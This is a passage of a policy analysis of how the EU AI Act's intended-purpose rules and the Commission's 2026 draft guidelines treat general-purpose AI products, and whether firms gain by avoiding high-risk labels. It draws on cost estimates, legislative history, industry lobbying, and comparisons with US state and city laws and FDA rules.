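The two figures measure different things, but both go back to a study that Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the Commission in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. For a reference AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight and accuracy would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. This assumes that the firm did none of these things before. A firm that already tests its software and keeps records would pay less.

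The larger figure comes mainly from the quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimate that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The top of the range plus one year's maintenance is roughly €400,000. A company sets up its quality management system once and can use it for every product, although people often quote €300,000 to €400,000 as the price of each high-risk system.

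A start-up whose first product is a hiring tool would save several hundred thousand euros by avoiding the high-risk category. A company that already sells medical software under strict quality rules or has another high-risk product would save closer to €29,000, plus the cost of the conformity assessment. The incentive to drop a named use is strongest for new and small firms.

All of these estimates are uncertain because they predate the final text, the technical standards and the simplifications of 2026. Nobody can check them against actual costs until the duties apply.

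### Fines

Yew and colleagues compare these costs with penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. That maximum applies to banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, or inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties or the transparency rules, and for providers of general-purpose models. In each case, the higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones.

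A firm that wrongly presents its hiring tool as a general assistant therefore risks a fine of 3%, not 7%, and using the higher figure overstates the risk of avoidance. The bans apply whatever a product is called, so a firm whose product infers emotions at work gains nothing by calling it an assistant.

### When the general label pays

A firm choosing between the two descriptions of its product can compare what it saves with what it risks. The general label pays if

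C > S + p × R

where C is the cost of complying with the high-risk duties, S is the profit lost by not advertising the use, p is the chance that an authority reclassifies the product as high-risk, and R is what reclassification would cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance would cost €300,000 and that selling the product as general-purpose would lose the firm €100,000, because some employers want software sold specifically for recruitment. The firm has a turnover of €20 million, so the largest fine would be €600,000. If an authority reclassified the product, the firm might pay that fine, spend €300,000 on compliance and lose €100,000 in cancelled contracts, a total of €1,000,000. If p is the chance of reclassification, the general label costs less on average when 100,000 + p × 1,000,000 is less than 300,000, which means p must be below 20%. At 10% the label saves the firm €100,000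 on average, and at 30% it loses the firm €100,000.

The break-even chance is (C − S) / R, and it changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | C | S | R | Label pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | €300,000 | €100,000 | €1,000,000 | 20% |
| The firm already has quality management | €30,000 | €100,000 | €1,000,000 | Never |
| The authority orders compliance but imposes no fine, and no customer leaves | €300,000 | €100,000 | €300,000 | 67% |
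| The broader product earns €100,000 more | €300,000 | −€100,000 | €1,000,000 | 40% |

If authorities only order firms to comply and never fine them, a firm risks little by using the general-purpose label, even when it expects authorities to reject it, because it would mostly just pay the compliance costs later. Whether firms believe they could be fined matters more than how high the maximum fine is. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it means an expected fine of €3 million, which is more than the whole cost of compliance.

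If a broader product earns more, the general-purpose label is profitable over a wider range of odds, though a firm expecting those higher earnings might well have built a broader product anyway.

Marketing the product to recruiters reduces lost sales (S) but raises the chance of reclassification (p), so the formula is wrong to treat the two as independent. The firm can win back recruiters by demonstrating the ranking feature, publishing a case study from a personnel department or training its sales staff to mention it, but each of these gives an authority evidence that recruitment was an intended purpose. A firm that says little enough to avoid reclassification may find that nobody buys its product to rank applicants.

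## Judging whether a general-purpose label is real

A firm benefits more from a general-purpose label when an authority is less likely to reject it. To reject the label, the authority has to show that the product's intended purpose includes a use on the Annex III list, whatever the firm calls the product. Whether it can do so depends on how the AI Act defines intended purpose and what evidence an inspector can use to prove it.

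### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documentation, including the specific context and conditions of use.

A brochure aimed at recruiters counts, but a manager's private hope that recruiters will buy the workplace assistant doesn't. "Statements" probably also covers what a salesperson tells a customer during a demonstration, though an authority would find that harder to prove than a sentence on a website.

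Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse doesn't require bad faith. A recruiter who uploads forty applications to the assistant and asks for the best five may see nothing wrong with it.

If hiring is part of the product's intended purpose, the provider has to test the assistant for hiring and meet the other high-risk duties. Otherwise, the recruiter is misusing the product, and the provider doesn't have to prepare for the request. The Act does make providers plan for foreseeable misuse, but only as part of the risk management system for a product that is already high-risk.

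The definitions also imply that a provider can foresee a use without intending it, since otherwise Article 3(13) would cover nothing. Much of the argument over the Commission's guidelines is about this distinction.

For Annex III, the European Commission's view is that intended purpose alone decides whether a system is on the list. The provider must assess that purpose before the product goes on sale, whether or not any customer has used the system that way yet. Records of later customer use can lead an authority to look more closely and can help show that a use was predictable, but they don't make a system high-risk by themselves. A listed use doesn't have to be the main one, so software that evaluates people can be high-risk even if that is only one of its purposes.

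### Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the draft guidelines

The Commission applies these definitions to general-purpose products in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Paragraph 10 contrasts purpose with misuse. Paragraph 11 tells providers to describe the system's functions and uses unambiguously and, if they intend it for many contexts, to describe those contexts. Paragraph 13 leaves the assessment to the provider, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities.

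Under the test in paragraph 12, the Commission will deem a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses if the provider's materials present it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies in particular where those uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. A line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote them. Providers should describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials.

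The Commission's list adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the materials in Article 3(12). Providers therefore have more places to record their exclusions, and inspectors have more documents to compare with the advertising.

DLA Piper reads paragraph 12 as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. To rebut it, a provider has to change what it publishes; showing that none of its customers works in recruitment isn't enough. Smith (2026) points out in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that this upsets assumptions some people had made about how the Act classifies general-purpose assistants.

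A footnote in the employment chapter of the same guidelines seems to conflict with this. Software that companies use to compare tenders will sometimes assess an offer from a self-employed person. Selecting self-employed people for work can be a high-risk use, but the Commission says that tender software isn't high-risk merely because it is "theoretically capable" of this. The two passages are compatible if capability matters only when the provider has claimed a broad range of uses, since tender software has a specific stated purpose. But the Commission adds that the software becomes high-risk if, in practice, it is used to select the person instead of the proposal. That condition depends on what customers do, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that only the intended purpose counts.

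By early December, the Commission had published only a draft of the guidelines, so paragraph 12 still has its May wording. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, but Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from them, so a provider that disagrees will need to document its reasons.

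### Three sets of materials for one product

Suppose the software firm changes its materials but not its workplace assistant, which will rank job applications if a recruiter asks.

The firm never mentions hiring. Its website calls the product an assistant for everything an office does, its instructions explain how to upload and compare documents, and its terms forbid only illegal use. The assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12 because the firm has presented it as broadly applicable and excluded no legal use, and a system that compares documents can predictably be used to compare job applications.

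An inspector would save dated copies of the website, instructions and terms, and ask for the technical documentation. To test whether the assistant can be used to shortlist job applicants, the inspector could ask it to rank a set of invented CVs against a job description. If customers had asked the firm's support desk for help with shortlisting, their messages would show that the firm could foresee this use.

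The firm's silence has this result only because the firm also claims that its product has broad uses. If it sold the product purely as a tool for drafting email, paragraph 12 wouldn't apply, even though the model inside could rank applicants.

It is less clear how far the deemed purpose extends. An assistant that can rank applicants can also mark essays and assess loan applications, so the firm may be deemed to have high-risk purposes in several areas at once. The draft gives no method for testing one product for all of them, and few providers could afford to try. In practice, paragraph 12 mostly pressures providers to write down limits.

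**The firm excludes hiring in its terms but advertises it.** The terms of service forbid use in recruitment, but the website describes a personnel department that cut its shortlisting time from three days to an hour, and the product includes a template for ranking candidates. The assistant is high-risk, and an authority hardly needs paragraph 12 to conclude this. The story is sales material and the template is close to an instruction for use, so hiring is an intended purpose under Article 3(12) itself. The exclusion is mainly evidence that the firm knew hiring was a regulated use.

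To judge whether a general-purpose label is real, an inspector needs evidence of how the firm markets the product, including slides, recorded webinars, demonstration scripts, replies to tenders from personnel departments, and the search terms the firm pays to advertise against. EU market surveillance law lets inspectors buy products under a cover identity, so an official could pose as a recruiter and ask for a demonstration. Doing this early helps, because a firm can edit its website as soon as it hears of an inquiry.

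**The firm excludes hiring in all its materials.** The website, instructions, terms and technical documentation all tell customers not to use the assistant to filter, score, rank or evaluate applicants. The firm offers no template for these tasks, and its sales staff don't demonstrate them. This puts hiring outside the assistant's intended purpose. A recruiter who ranks applicants anyway is misusing the product, and the employer may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The firm still has to exclude the other listed uses that the assistant could serve, such as marking exams, because the hiring ban doesn't cover them.

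Paragraph 12 is about how providers describe limits and doesn't mention technical blocks, so the assistant apparently doesn't have to refuse recruitment tasks. A refusal would still be good evidence that the firm is serious about excluding recruitment, while a "compare candidates" button would be good evidence against it. An inspector would look for features that make sense only in recruitment, and for internal reports on how customers use the product. If the firm knows that a third of its customers rank applicants and designs the next version around them, its exclusion is hard to believe.

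The exclusion doesn't have to cover everything a personnel department does. According to the examples in *Employment*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, the recruitment entry doesn't cover software that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements or software that answers new employees' questions about company policy. The firm can advertise those uses without triggering that entry.

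Scheduling interviews and sending acknowledgement emails are more awkward, because the Commission treats them as recruitment uses that qualify for an exception. A firm that advertises the assistant for interview scheduling would therefore have to write an assessment, register the product and convince the authority that scheduling is separate from the assistant's ability to rank the same candidates.

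The Act gives inspectors less help when a firm denies that its product has a listed purpose than when it claims an exemption. Article 80 sets out a special procedure for re-examining a product that its provider has exempted. A firm that says its assistant has nothing to do with recruitment hasn't claimed an exemption, so the authority has to rely on its general powers to investigate products.

### Purpose or capability

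The strongest public objections to paragraph 12 come from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses. In its July reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA complained that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. Paragraph 90 denies the exceptions to components of larger systems that influence high-risk decisions. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reported similar worries among business groups when the consultation closed.

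BSA's *Draft Guidelines … Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach*, an article from September 2026, argues that general-purpose systems can by nature serve many purposes, and that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. If providers had to prevent them all to stay out of the high-risk category, every general-purpose system would be classified as high-risk. Classification would then depend on what a system can do, whereas under the Act it depends on what the system is for. BSA adds that the Commission shouldn't make such a large change through guidance.

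This overstates what the draft requires. Paragraph 12 requires providers to describe limits consistently, and a firm can do that for a product that is still technically able to rank applicants. The assistant whose materials all exclude the listed uses is a general-purpose system and isn't high-risk, so the draft doesn't eliminate the category.

BSA's objection to the words "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" is stronger. In Article 3(13), foreseeability describes uses outside the intended purpose, so the Commission can't show that a provider intended a use by showing that the provider could have foreseen it. But deleting the sentence that contains those words, as BSA wants, would achieve little, because the sentence before it already deems broadly presented systems without consistent limits to be high-risk. The rule might even become wider without the reference to feasibility.

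BSA also relies on Article 25, which covers anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a general-purpose system that wasn't high-risk. Legislators evidently expected such systems to exist, but they would exist under paragraph 12 too, so the article is consistent with both readings. DLA Piper goes further and argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose. That conflicts with Article 3(12), which gives this role to the provider.

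Other parts of the Act support the Commission's view. As adopted in 2024, the Act required national authorities to work with the AI Office when they suspected a breach by a general-purpose system that deployers could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. That requirement would make little sense if a general-purpose label took a system outside the rules. A 2022 Council draft spelled out when excluding high-risk uses would exempt a general-purpose system. The final Act has no such provision, so the Commission had to work out an answer from the definition of intended purpose.

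How well paragraph 12 fits that definition depends on what the provider has claimed. A firm that sells an assistant for "any task in your office" has arguably specified ranking applicants, and has no grounds to object if an authority reads the claim literally. It is less clear that a firm has specified this use if it lists a dozen office tasks and leaves out hiring, since Article 3(12) refers to the *specific* context and conditions of use. If the Court of Justice narrows paragraph 12, it will probably do so for firms of this second kind.

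### Whether a disclaimer should be enough

Supporters of paragraph 12 worry that without it any provider could escape the Act with one sentence in its terms of service. A member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, whose roughly 180 members give the Commission's AI Office technical advice, makes this case under the name abeldantas in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. The piece argues that industry critics misrepresent paragraph 12, because it covers only systems whose providers present them as able to do anything and don't genuinely limit high-risk uses.

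The same post argues that providers can constrain their models, since they already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many people have good reasons to ask how well a CV matches a job description, whereas almost nobody has one for requesting a bomb recipe. The Commission gives software that helps job seekers tailor their CVs to a vacancy as an example of something outside the recruitment entry. An assistant often can't tell whether the person uploading a CV is an applicant or a recruiter, so a block strict enough to stop recruiters would also stop many applicants.

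This difficulty helps BSA's case against compulsory technical blocks, but it doesn't show that a disclaimer should outweigh contrary advertising. BSA doesn't quite ask for that. It wants the Commission to take contractual limits into account, and to accept that a system isn't high-risk if its provider presents it for general use and makes clear that it wasn't designed specifically for a high-risk use. Under that wording, though, a firm could advertise a product for any office task and say in the same brochure that it wasn't designed specifically for hiring. Both statements might be true, and recruiters would still understand that they could use it for that.

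BSA also reasonably asks for examples of contracts and documentation that limit use "consistently". The draft has many examples of hiring tools, but paragraph 12 has none to show a provider of a general assistant which wording would be enough or how many stray mentions of recruitment would undo the limit.

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* summarises the reply of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group. The group wants broader high-risk coverage in education and welfare, but its concern about general-purpose AI overlaps with BSA's. It notes that a general-purpose model may become high-risk when someone deploys it, even if its provider never intended that, and asks the Commission to specify when the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

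### What each reading would lead providers to do

The invented figures from the cost comparison show how the two readings change a firm's choices. In that example, complying costs €300,000, having an authority reject the label costs €1,000,000, and not advertising to recruiters costs €100,000 in lost profit.

Under the Commission's draft, a firm that excludes hiring as a use everywhere loses the €100,000 but runs almost no risk of rejection, so it is €200,000 better off than if it complied. A firm that doesn't mention hiring but claims its system has broad uses gains only if the chance of rejection is below 20%. A firm that advertises to recruiters behind a disclaimer loses no sales, so it gains if the chance is below 30%, but its advertising makes rejection much more likely.

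Most providers that don't want the high-risk duties would therefore copy their exclusions into every document and remove recruitment from their marketing. Some would sell a separate hiring product that complies, but they would have to keep it apart from the assistant, because the Commission assesses connected components as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision. A few might accept the duties for the whole assistant, which makes sense mainly for firms with many customers in regulated fields.

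If authorities accepted BSA's wording, a firm could describe its assistant as suitable for any office work, add that it wasn't designed specifically for hiring, and keep many of the recruiters who use it. It would save almost all of the €300,000. The maker of a specialised ranking tool would then be competing with a product that does the same job without the compliance costs. It would have a good reason to turn its tool into a feature of a general assistant, which would change what developers build as well as how they describe it.

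The Commission's reading makes reframing more expensive but doesn't remove the incentive, because a firm that openly gives up recruiters as customers still saves money. It also can't stop personnel staff from uploading CVs to an assistant their employer bought for email. Applicants ranked this way would be protected only if the employer took on the provider's duties, and an employer that hasn't read the exclusion may not know it has those duties.

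## What AI developers have done so far

If the cost calculations are right, some developers gain by naming no high-risk use. Developers' behaviour since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 is a partial test of this. Their lobbying is the best documented, because journalists and campaigners obtained meeting notes and unpublished drafts. Their contract terms are public and easy to compare. There is much less evidence about changes in labels, and no public evidence so far that a developer turned a specialised product into a general one to avoid the high-risk rules.

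### General-purpose AI in the drafts of the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. It classified systems by intended purpose, so it "effectively exempted" developers of general models from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*.

In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which then chaired the member states' negotiations in the Council, made the exemption explicit. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the key passage, which says that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so selling one would trigger no duties. A progress report from the same month, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), explains that the maker of a general system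 may have little influence over whether a product built on it complies. Anyone who specified a purpose for the system and sold it for that purpose would become the provider instead.

Under that draft, the software firm would have taken on high-risk duties if it advertised its ranking tool, but not if it sold its workplace assistant without a stated purpose. Every later draft gave firms less to gain from labelling a product as general-purpose.

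The Council of the EU then changed direction. Its French presidency drafted new Articles 4a to 4c in a Council text in May 2022, and ministers unanimously adopted a revised version that December in the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Article 4b covered every general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Commission would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, and these systems would then have to meet them. Where the requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, Article 4b replaced this with its possible use.

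Article 4c exempted providers that explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

Taken literally, the exemption's condition would have ruled out almost every capable assistant. The software firm could have excluded hiring from the assistant's uses, but it could hardly have claimed to have no reason to expect recruiters to upload CVs. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines is more lenient, because a consistent exclusion seems to hold there even when misuse is predictable.

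Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers noticed the gap in the Act after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This account fits Parliament better than the Council, whose text is dated 25 November 2022, five days before the release. Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, put duties on the providers of foundation models, large models that other firms can adapt to many tasks. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the aim as catching problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the model's final application.

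In autumn 2023, Italy, France and Germany backed the AI Act as a whole but opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), set out the principle that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", as quoted by TechInformed. It proposed compulsory codes of conduct instead. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that these codes would require developers to publish technical sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies and the intended uses.

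Negotiators reached a deal on the Act on 8 December 2023. A draft from that week, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), covered models and systems separately and exempted most open-source models from most duties. The final Act applies duties directly to general-purpose models and classifies finished systems by intended purpose. It omits the Council's "possible use" rule and its accompanying exemption.

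| Text | General-purpose AI | What a provider gained by naming no high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No specific rules | Probably freedom from the high-risk duties |
| Council draft, November 2021 | No intended purpose, by definition | Freedom from all duties |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements wherever a high-risk use is possible | Nothing, unless it excluded all such uses in good faith |
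| Parliament, June 2023 | Separate duties for foundation models | Lighter duties, some of which no label removes |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Duties for models; systems classified by intended purpose | Depends on how authorities treat broad marketing |

### What companies asked for

OpenAI opposed the Council's approach while member states were still drafting it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, drew on documents that TIME magazine obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, weeks after the French draft. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default.

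OpenAI made its case in a seven-page white paper that September. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes. It described its safeguards, such as a ban on generating images of specific people, and worried that the proposed wording might "inadvertently" classify all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that deliberately apply AI to a high-risk use.

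In the white paper, OpenAI also asked for exceptions within the listed areas. It argued that drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to select from, shouldn't count as high-risk. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines also exclude drafting job descriptions from the high-risk category, provided that a recruiter has set the requirements.

The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 matched several of OpenAI's requests. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out an amendment OpenAI had opposed, which would have made systems high-risk if their output could pass as human work. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, pointed to a new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions.

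It is hard to say how much OpenAI itself achieved, because industry groups were lobbying too. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' groups, complained in 2022 that broad rules for general-purpose AI went against the Act's risk-based approach. CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, later led 15 associations in asking lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications rather than the underlying technology. The outcome was also mixed. The 2021 proposal had placed no duties on a company that only made a general model, but Parliament's text placed several. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category of foundation models.

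The lobbying shows that large developers understood how the classification would benefit them, which supports the claim that the incentive exists. It does not show that they relabelled their systems as general-purpose. GPT-3 was a general model before the Commission proposed the Act, and OpenAI described it accurately.

Critics answered in April 2023 with a policy brief signed by more than 50 organisations and individuals. Its summary, the AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, argues that developers introduce some risks when they choose training data and design the model, and that firms further down the chain can't effectively remove these risks because they often lack the resources and access to the model. The signatories therefore asked lawmakers not to let developers shed responsibility through "a standard legal disclaimer". The Ada Lovelace Institute's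 *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) made the same objection, naming Article 4c.

Article 4c required good faith and action against misuse as well as a disclaimer. The critics still had reason to worry, because an authority would have had to prove what a provider expected its customers to do, mostly from documents the provider held.

### Exclusions in contracts

Article 4c is not in the final Act, but some providers of general-purpose systems were still barring high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies, the contract terms that set out what customers may not do with a product, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, written for the news service MLex. He linked this directly to the Act. His article is the closest thing to evidence that developers have changed what they say about their products because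 of the rules, but it names no provider that did so, and its examples involving Copilot and ChatGPT are hypothetical.

It was not clear at the time whether a provider needed such a ban. The full text, which CEE Legal Matters reprinted, cites Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance, who thought a provider could argue that it hadn't designed its system specifically for a high-risk purpose, even if it didn't prevent that use. Bertuzzi adds that regulators might see a policy permitting a high-risk use as an admission that the use is part of the product. He concludes that either position could be argued without clear guidance. This uncertainty gave a cautious provider good reason to write a ban.

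Providers that ban some uses can lose sales. Savova said that the most advanced customers already study acceptable use policies when they negotiate licences. Victoria Hordern of Taylor Wessing could imagine providers competing on how broad their permitted uses are. Bertuzzi describes a possible compromise, in which a provider forbids CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. Under the 2026 draft guidelines, these exceptions would probably undermine the general exclusion unless the provider sold those clients a separate version.

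He also suggests that a rejected applicant could uncover a breach by using EU data protection law to ask the employer for their personal data, which might show that an AI system had influenced the decision. Few applicants are likely to do this, but it doesn't depend on an inspector choosing the right firm.

The published policies of three large developers do not exclude every listed use, contrary to the simplest prediction. OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023 prohibited automated decisions about eligibility for credit, employment, education or public assistance. The October 2025 version lists more sensitive areas, including migration, law enforcement and safety components of products, but prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in them only when there is no human review.

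Until December 2024, Google's policy barred automated decisions in fields such as employment, housing and insurance. The reworded policy bars them only where nobody supervises the system, though Google said it had always allowed such uses with human oversight. Anthropic's policy of June 2024 went further and listed CV screening and hiring tools as permitted uses, provided that a qualified person reviews the output and the customer discloses the use of AI. From September 2025, Anthropic applied those conditions only to products that consumers use directly.

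A recruiter who asks an assistant to rank applicants and then makes the final choice would comply with OpenAI's and Google's wording, but the Commission treats this kind of ranking as high-risk. These clauses therefore don't put hiring outside a product's intended purpose, and Anthropic's clause mentions hiring explicitly. The clauses look more like protection against discrimination claims and bad publicity than a way around the AI Act. Product-specific or regional terms may be stricter, and providers had little reason to align their wording with the Commission's views before May 2026.

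### Two American laws

Colorado's 2024 law also dealt with general chatbots through acceptable use policies. It defined a high-risk system as one that, when deployed, makes a consequential decision about someone's job, loan, housing or similar interest, or is a substantial factor in making it. It exempted technology that converses with consumers to inform them or answer questions, if an acceptable use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. But the exemption ended as soon as the chatbot was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so it would have protected fewer products than it seems.

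The workplace assistant could therefore have qualified for the exemption while it answered questions about holiday pay and lost it when an employer relied on the assistant to rank applicants. Colorado's rule depended on what the system did, so calling it general-purpose would not have helped much.

Colorado's original law never took effect, so nobody had to rely on the exemption, and we can't tell how developers would have behaved under the law. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027.

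Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to obtain a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The employer has the same duties whether it uses a specialised ranking tool or a general assistant.

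For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools because a recruiter's judgement carried enough weight. An outsider can't tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to publish their reasoning. The researchers call this "null compliance".

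In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years.

This evidence is about employers, not developers, and doesn't directly concern general-purpose labels. It does bear on the chance of detection, which affects the value of a label. In the invented example, the general label was worth using if the chance of reclassification was below 20%. An inspectorate that finds a problem at one company in 32 leaves even the firms it inspects well below that level, while one that finds problems at 17 in 32 leaves firms well above it if inspections are common.

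### Telling reframing from the general trend

Software firms have been moving from specialised tools to general assistants for commercial reasons, so vaguer marketing is weak evidence that the Act influenced them. ChatGPT appeared between the Council's text and Parliament's vote, so a simple before-and-after comparison of marketing from those years would attribute to the Act changes that ChatGPT caused. The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, provide a better point of comparison. A firm that added matching exclusions to its website, instructions and contracts over the next few weeks was probably reacting to the guidelines. The evidence would be stronger if several firms did so at once and then stopped when the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July.

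Comparing countries helps to remove the trend. Suppose that 80% of the sales pages for a sample of hiring products mention ranking candidates, both in the EU and in the United States. Two years later the figure is 50% in the EU and 65% in the United States. The estimated effect of the Act is the EU change minus the American change:

(50 − 80) − (65 − 80) = −15 percentage points

If the American pages show what the EU pages would have looked like without the Act, half of the fall in the EU would have happened anyway. (The figures are invented.) The method underestimates the Act's effect when a firm uses one website and one set of terms worldwide, because the Act then changes the American pages too.

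Developers sometimes set different terms for different regions. When Meta released the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images in September 2024, it did not license them to people or companies based in the EU. Meta had already blamed unpredictable European regulation for such a decision. The dispute was mainly about data protection, so it isn't a case of reframing, but it shows that a firm will write separate European terms when a rule matters enough to it.

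The Act's own distinctions allow another comparison, even for firms with one worldwide website. Annex III lists software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals but not software that scores companies. The two kinds of product use similar technology and have similar customers. If descriptions grew vaguer only for the software that scores individuals, the general trend would be a poor explanation.

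It also matters whether the product changed along with its description. A researcher could use archived copies of the firm's website to see how the description changed, then run the same invented CVs through the old and new versions of the product to check whether the ranking feature works the same way in both. If it does, and the firm still sells to personnel departments, the new description is probably reframing. A firm that adds an exclusion and stops selling to recruiters has changed its business, as the Commission's draft requires of providers that want to avoid the high-risk duties.

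None of these comparisons has yet produced a documented case, and Yew and colleagues, who looked for avoidance under the Act more broadly, also found few. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) comes closest to direct testimony. The researchers conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025 and held a workshop. They report that some companies deliberately limit or avoid high-risk AI systems, even when they lose business as a result.

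Their summary of themes also includes "Positioning to Minimize Regulatory Exposure", which sounds like reframing, but they give no example of it. The sample is small, and the researchers chose participants for their range of views, so the interviews can't show how common any practice is. Companies also have a reason to stress a law's burden when they know politicians are discussing how to simplify it.

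Companies that avoid high-risk systems change what they build or buy, not just how they label it, but they do not necessarily make their products more general. For example, a firm that abandons a ranking tool and sells nothing in its place has responded to the rules without moving towards general-purpose AI.

The interviews suggest that the rules could also favour general products through buyers' choices. Participants said that customers increasingly turn to large providers because they assume that these comply better, and one named Adobe and Microsoft as offering a solid basis. Large providers tend to sell broad products. If an employer replaced a small firm's hiring tool with a large firm's assistant for this reason, the market would shift towards general products even if no developer had relabelled or redesigned anything.

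Evidence of how the rules affect product design may not appear for some time. The grace period for systems on sale before December 2027 gives vendors of hiring software a reason to release specialised tools early and then leave them unchanged. The lack of redesigned products today is therefore weak evidence that the rules will have no effect on design later.

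## Health and therapy software

For decades, medical device law has used a trigger much like the AI Act's, so firms have had time to respond to it. If a maker intends its software to diagnose or treat disease, the software is normally a medical device and may need a regulator's permission before sale. Similar software sold for fitness may not need permission. Courts have ruled on makers who disclaimed a medical purpose, and in a few recent cases companies have changed a product's description or withdrawn the product.

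### How the FDA infers intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. American law defines a device partly by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the definition can cover software.

The FDA doesn't have to accept the maker's account of a product's intended use. Under 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*), intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what the firm's people say or write, the product's design, or how the firm distributes it. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) lists other evidence the agency may use, including directions to sales staff, internal documents, well-known misuses of a product and claims the firm never made public.

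The FDA's test for intended use is wider than the AI Act's intended purpose test, which relies on the provider's own materials. The FDA can also consider whether a firm knows that customers use its product for something it doesn't advertise. A firm doesn't "intend" a new use solely because it knows that health care providers use its device that way, but this limit covers only use by professionals, and only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review. A firm that knows the public describes symptoms to its unreviewed chatbot can't rely on it.

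Courts have interpreted intended use more narrowly than the regulation does. According to an older article in The National Law Review, they have, with very few exceptions, determined it from the claims a maker used to promote its product. An FDA case based only on design or known use would therefore be open to challenge.

### Wellness products

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a device, including software for a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under its own *General Wellness* policy, revised in January 2026, the FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness, even if some of them are technically devices.

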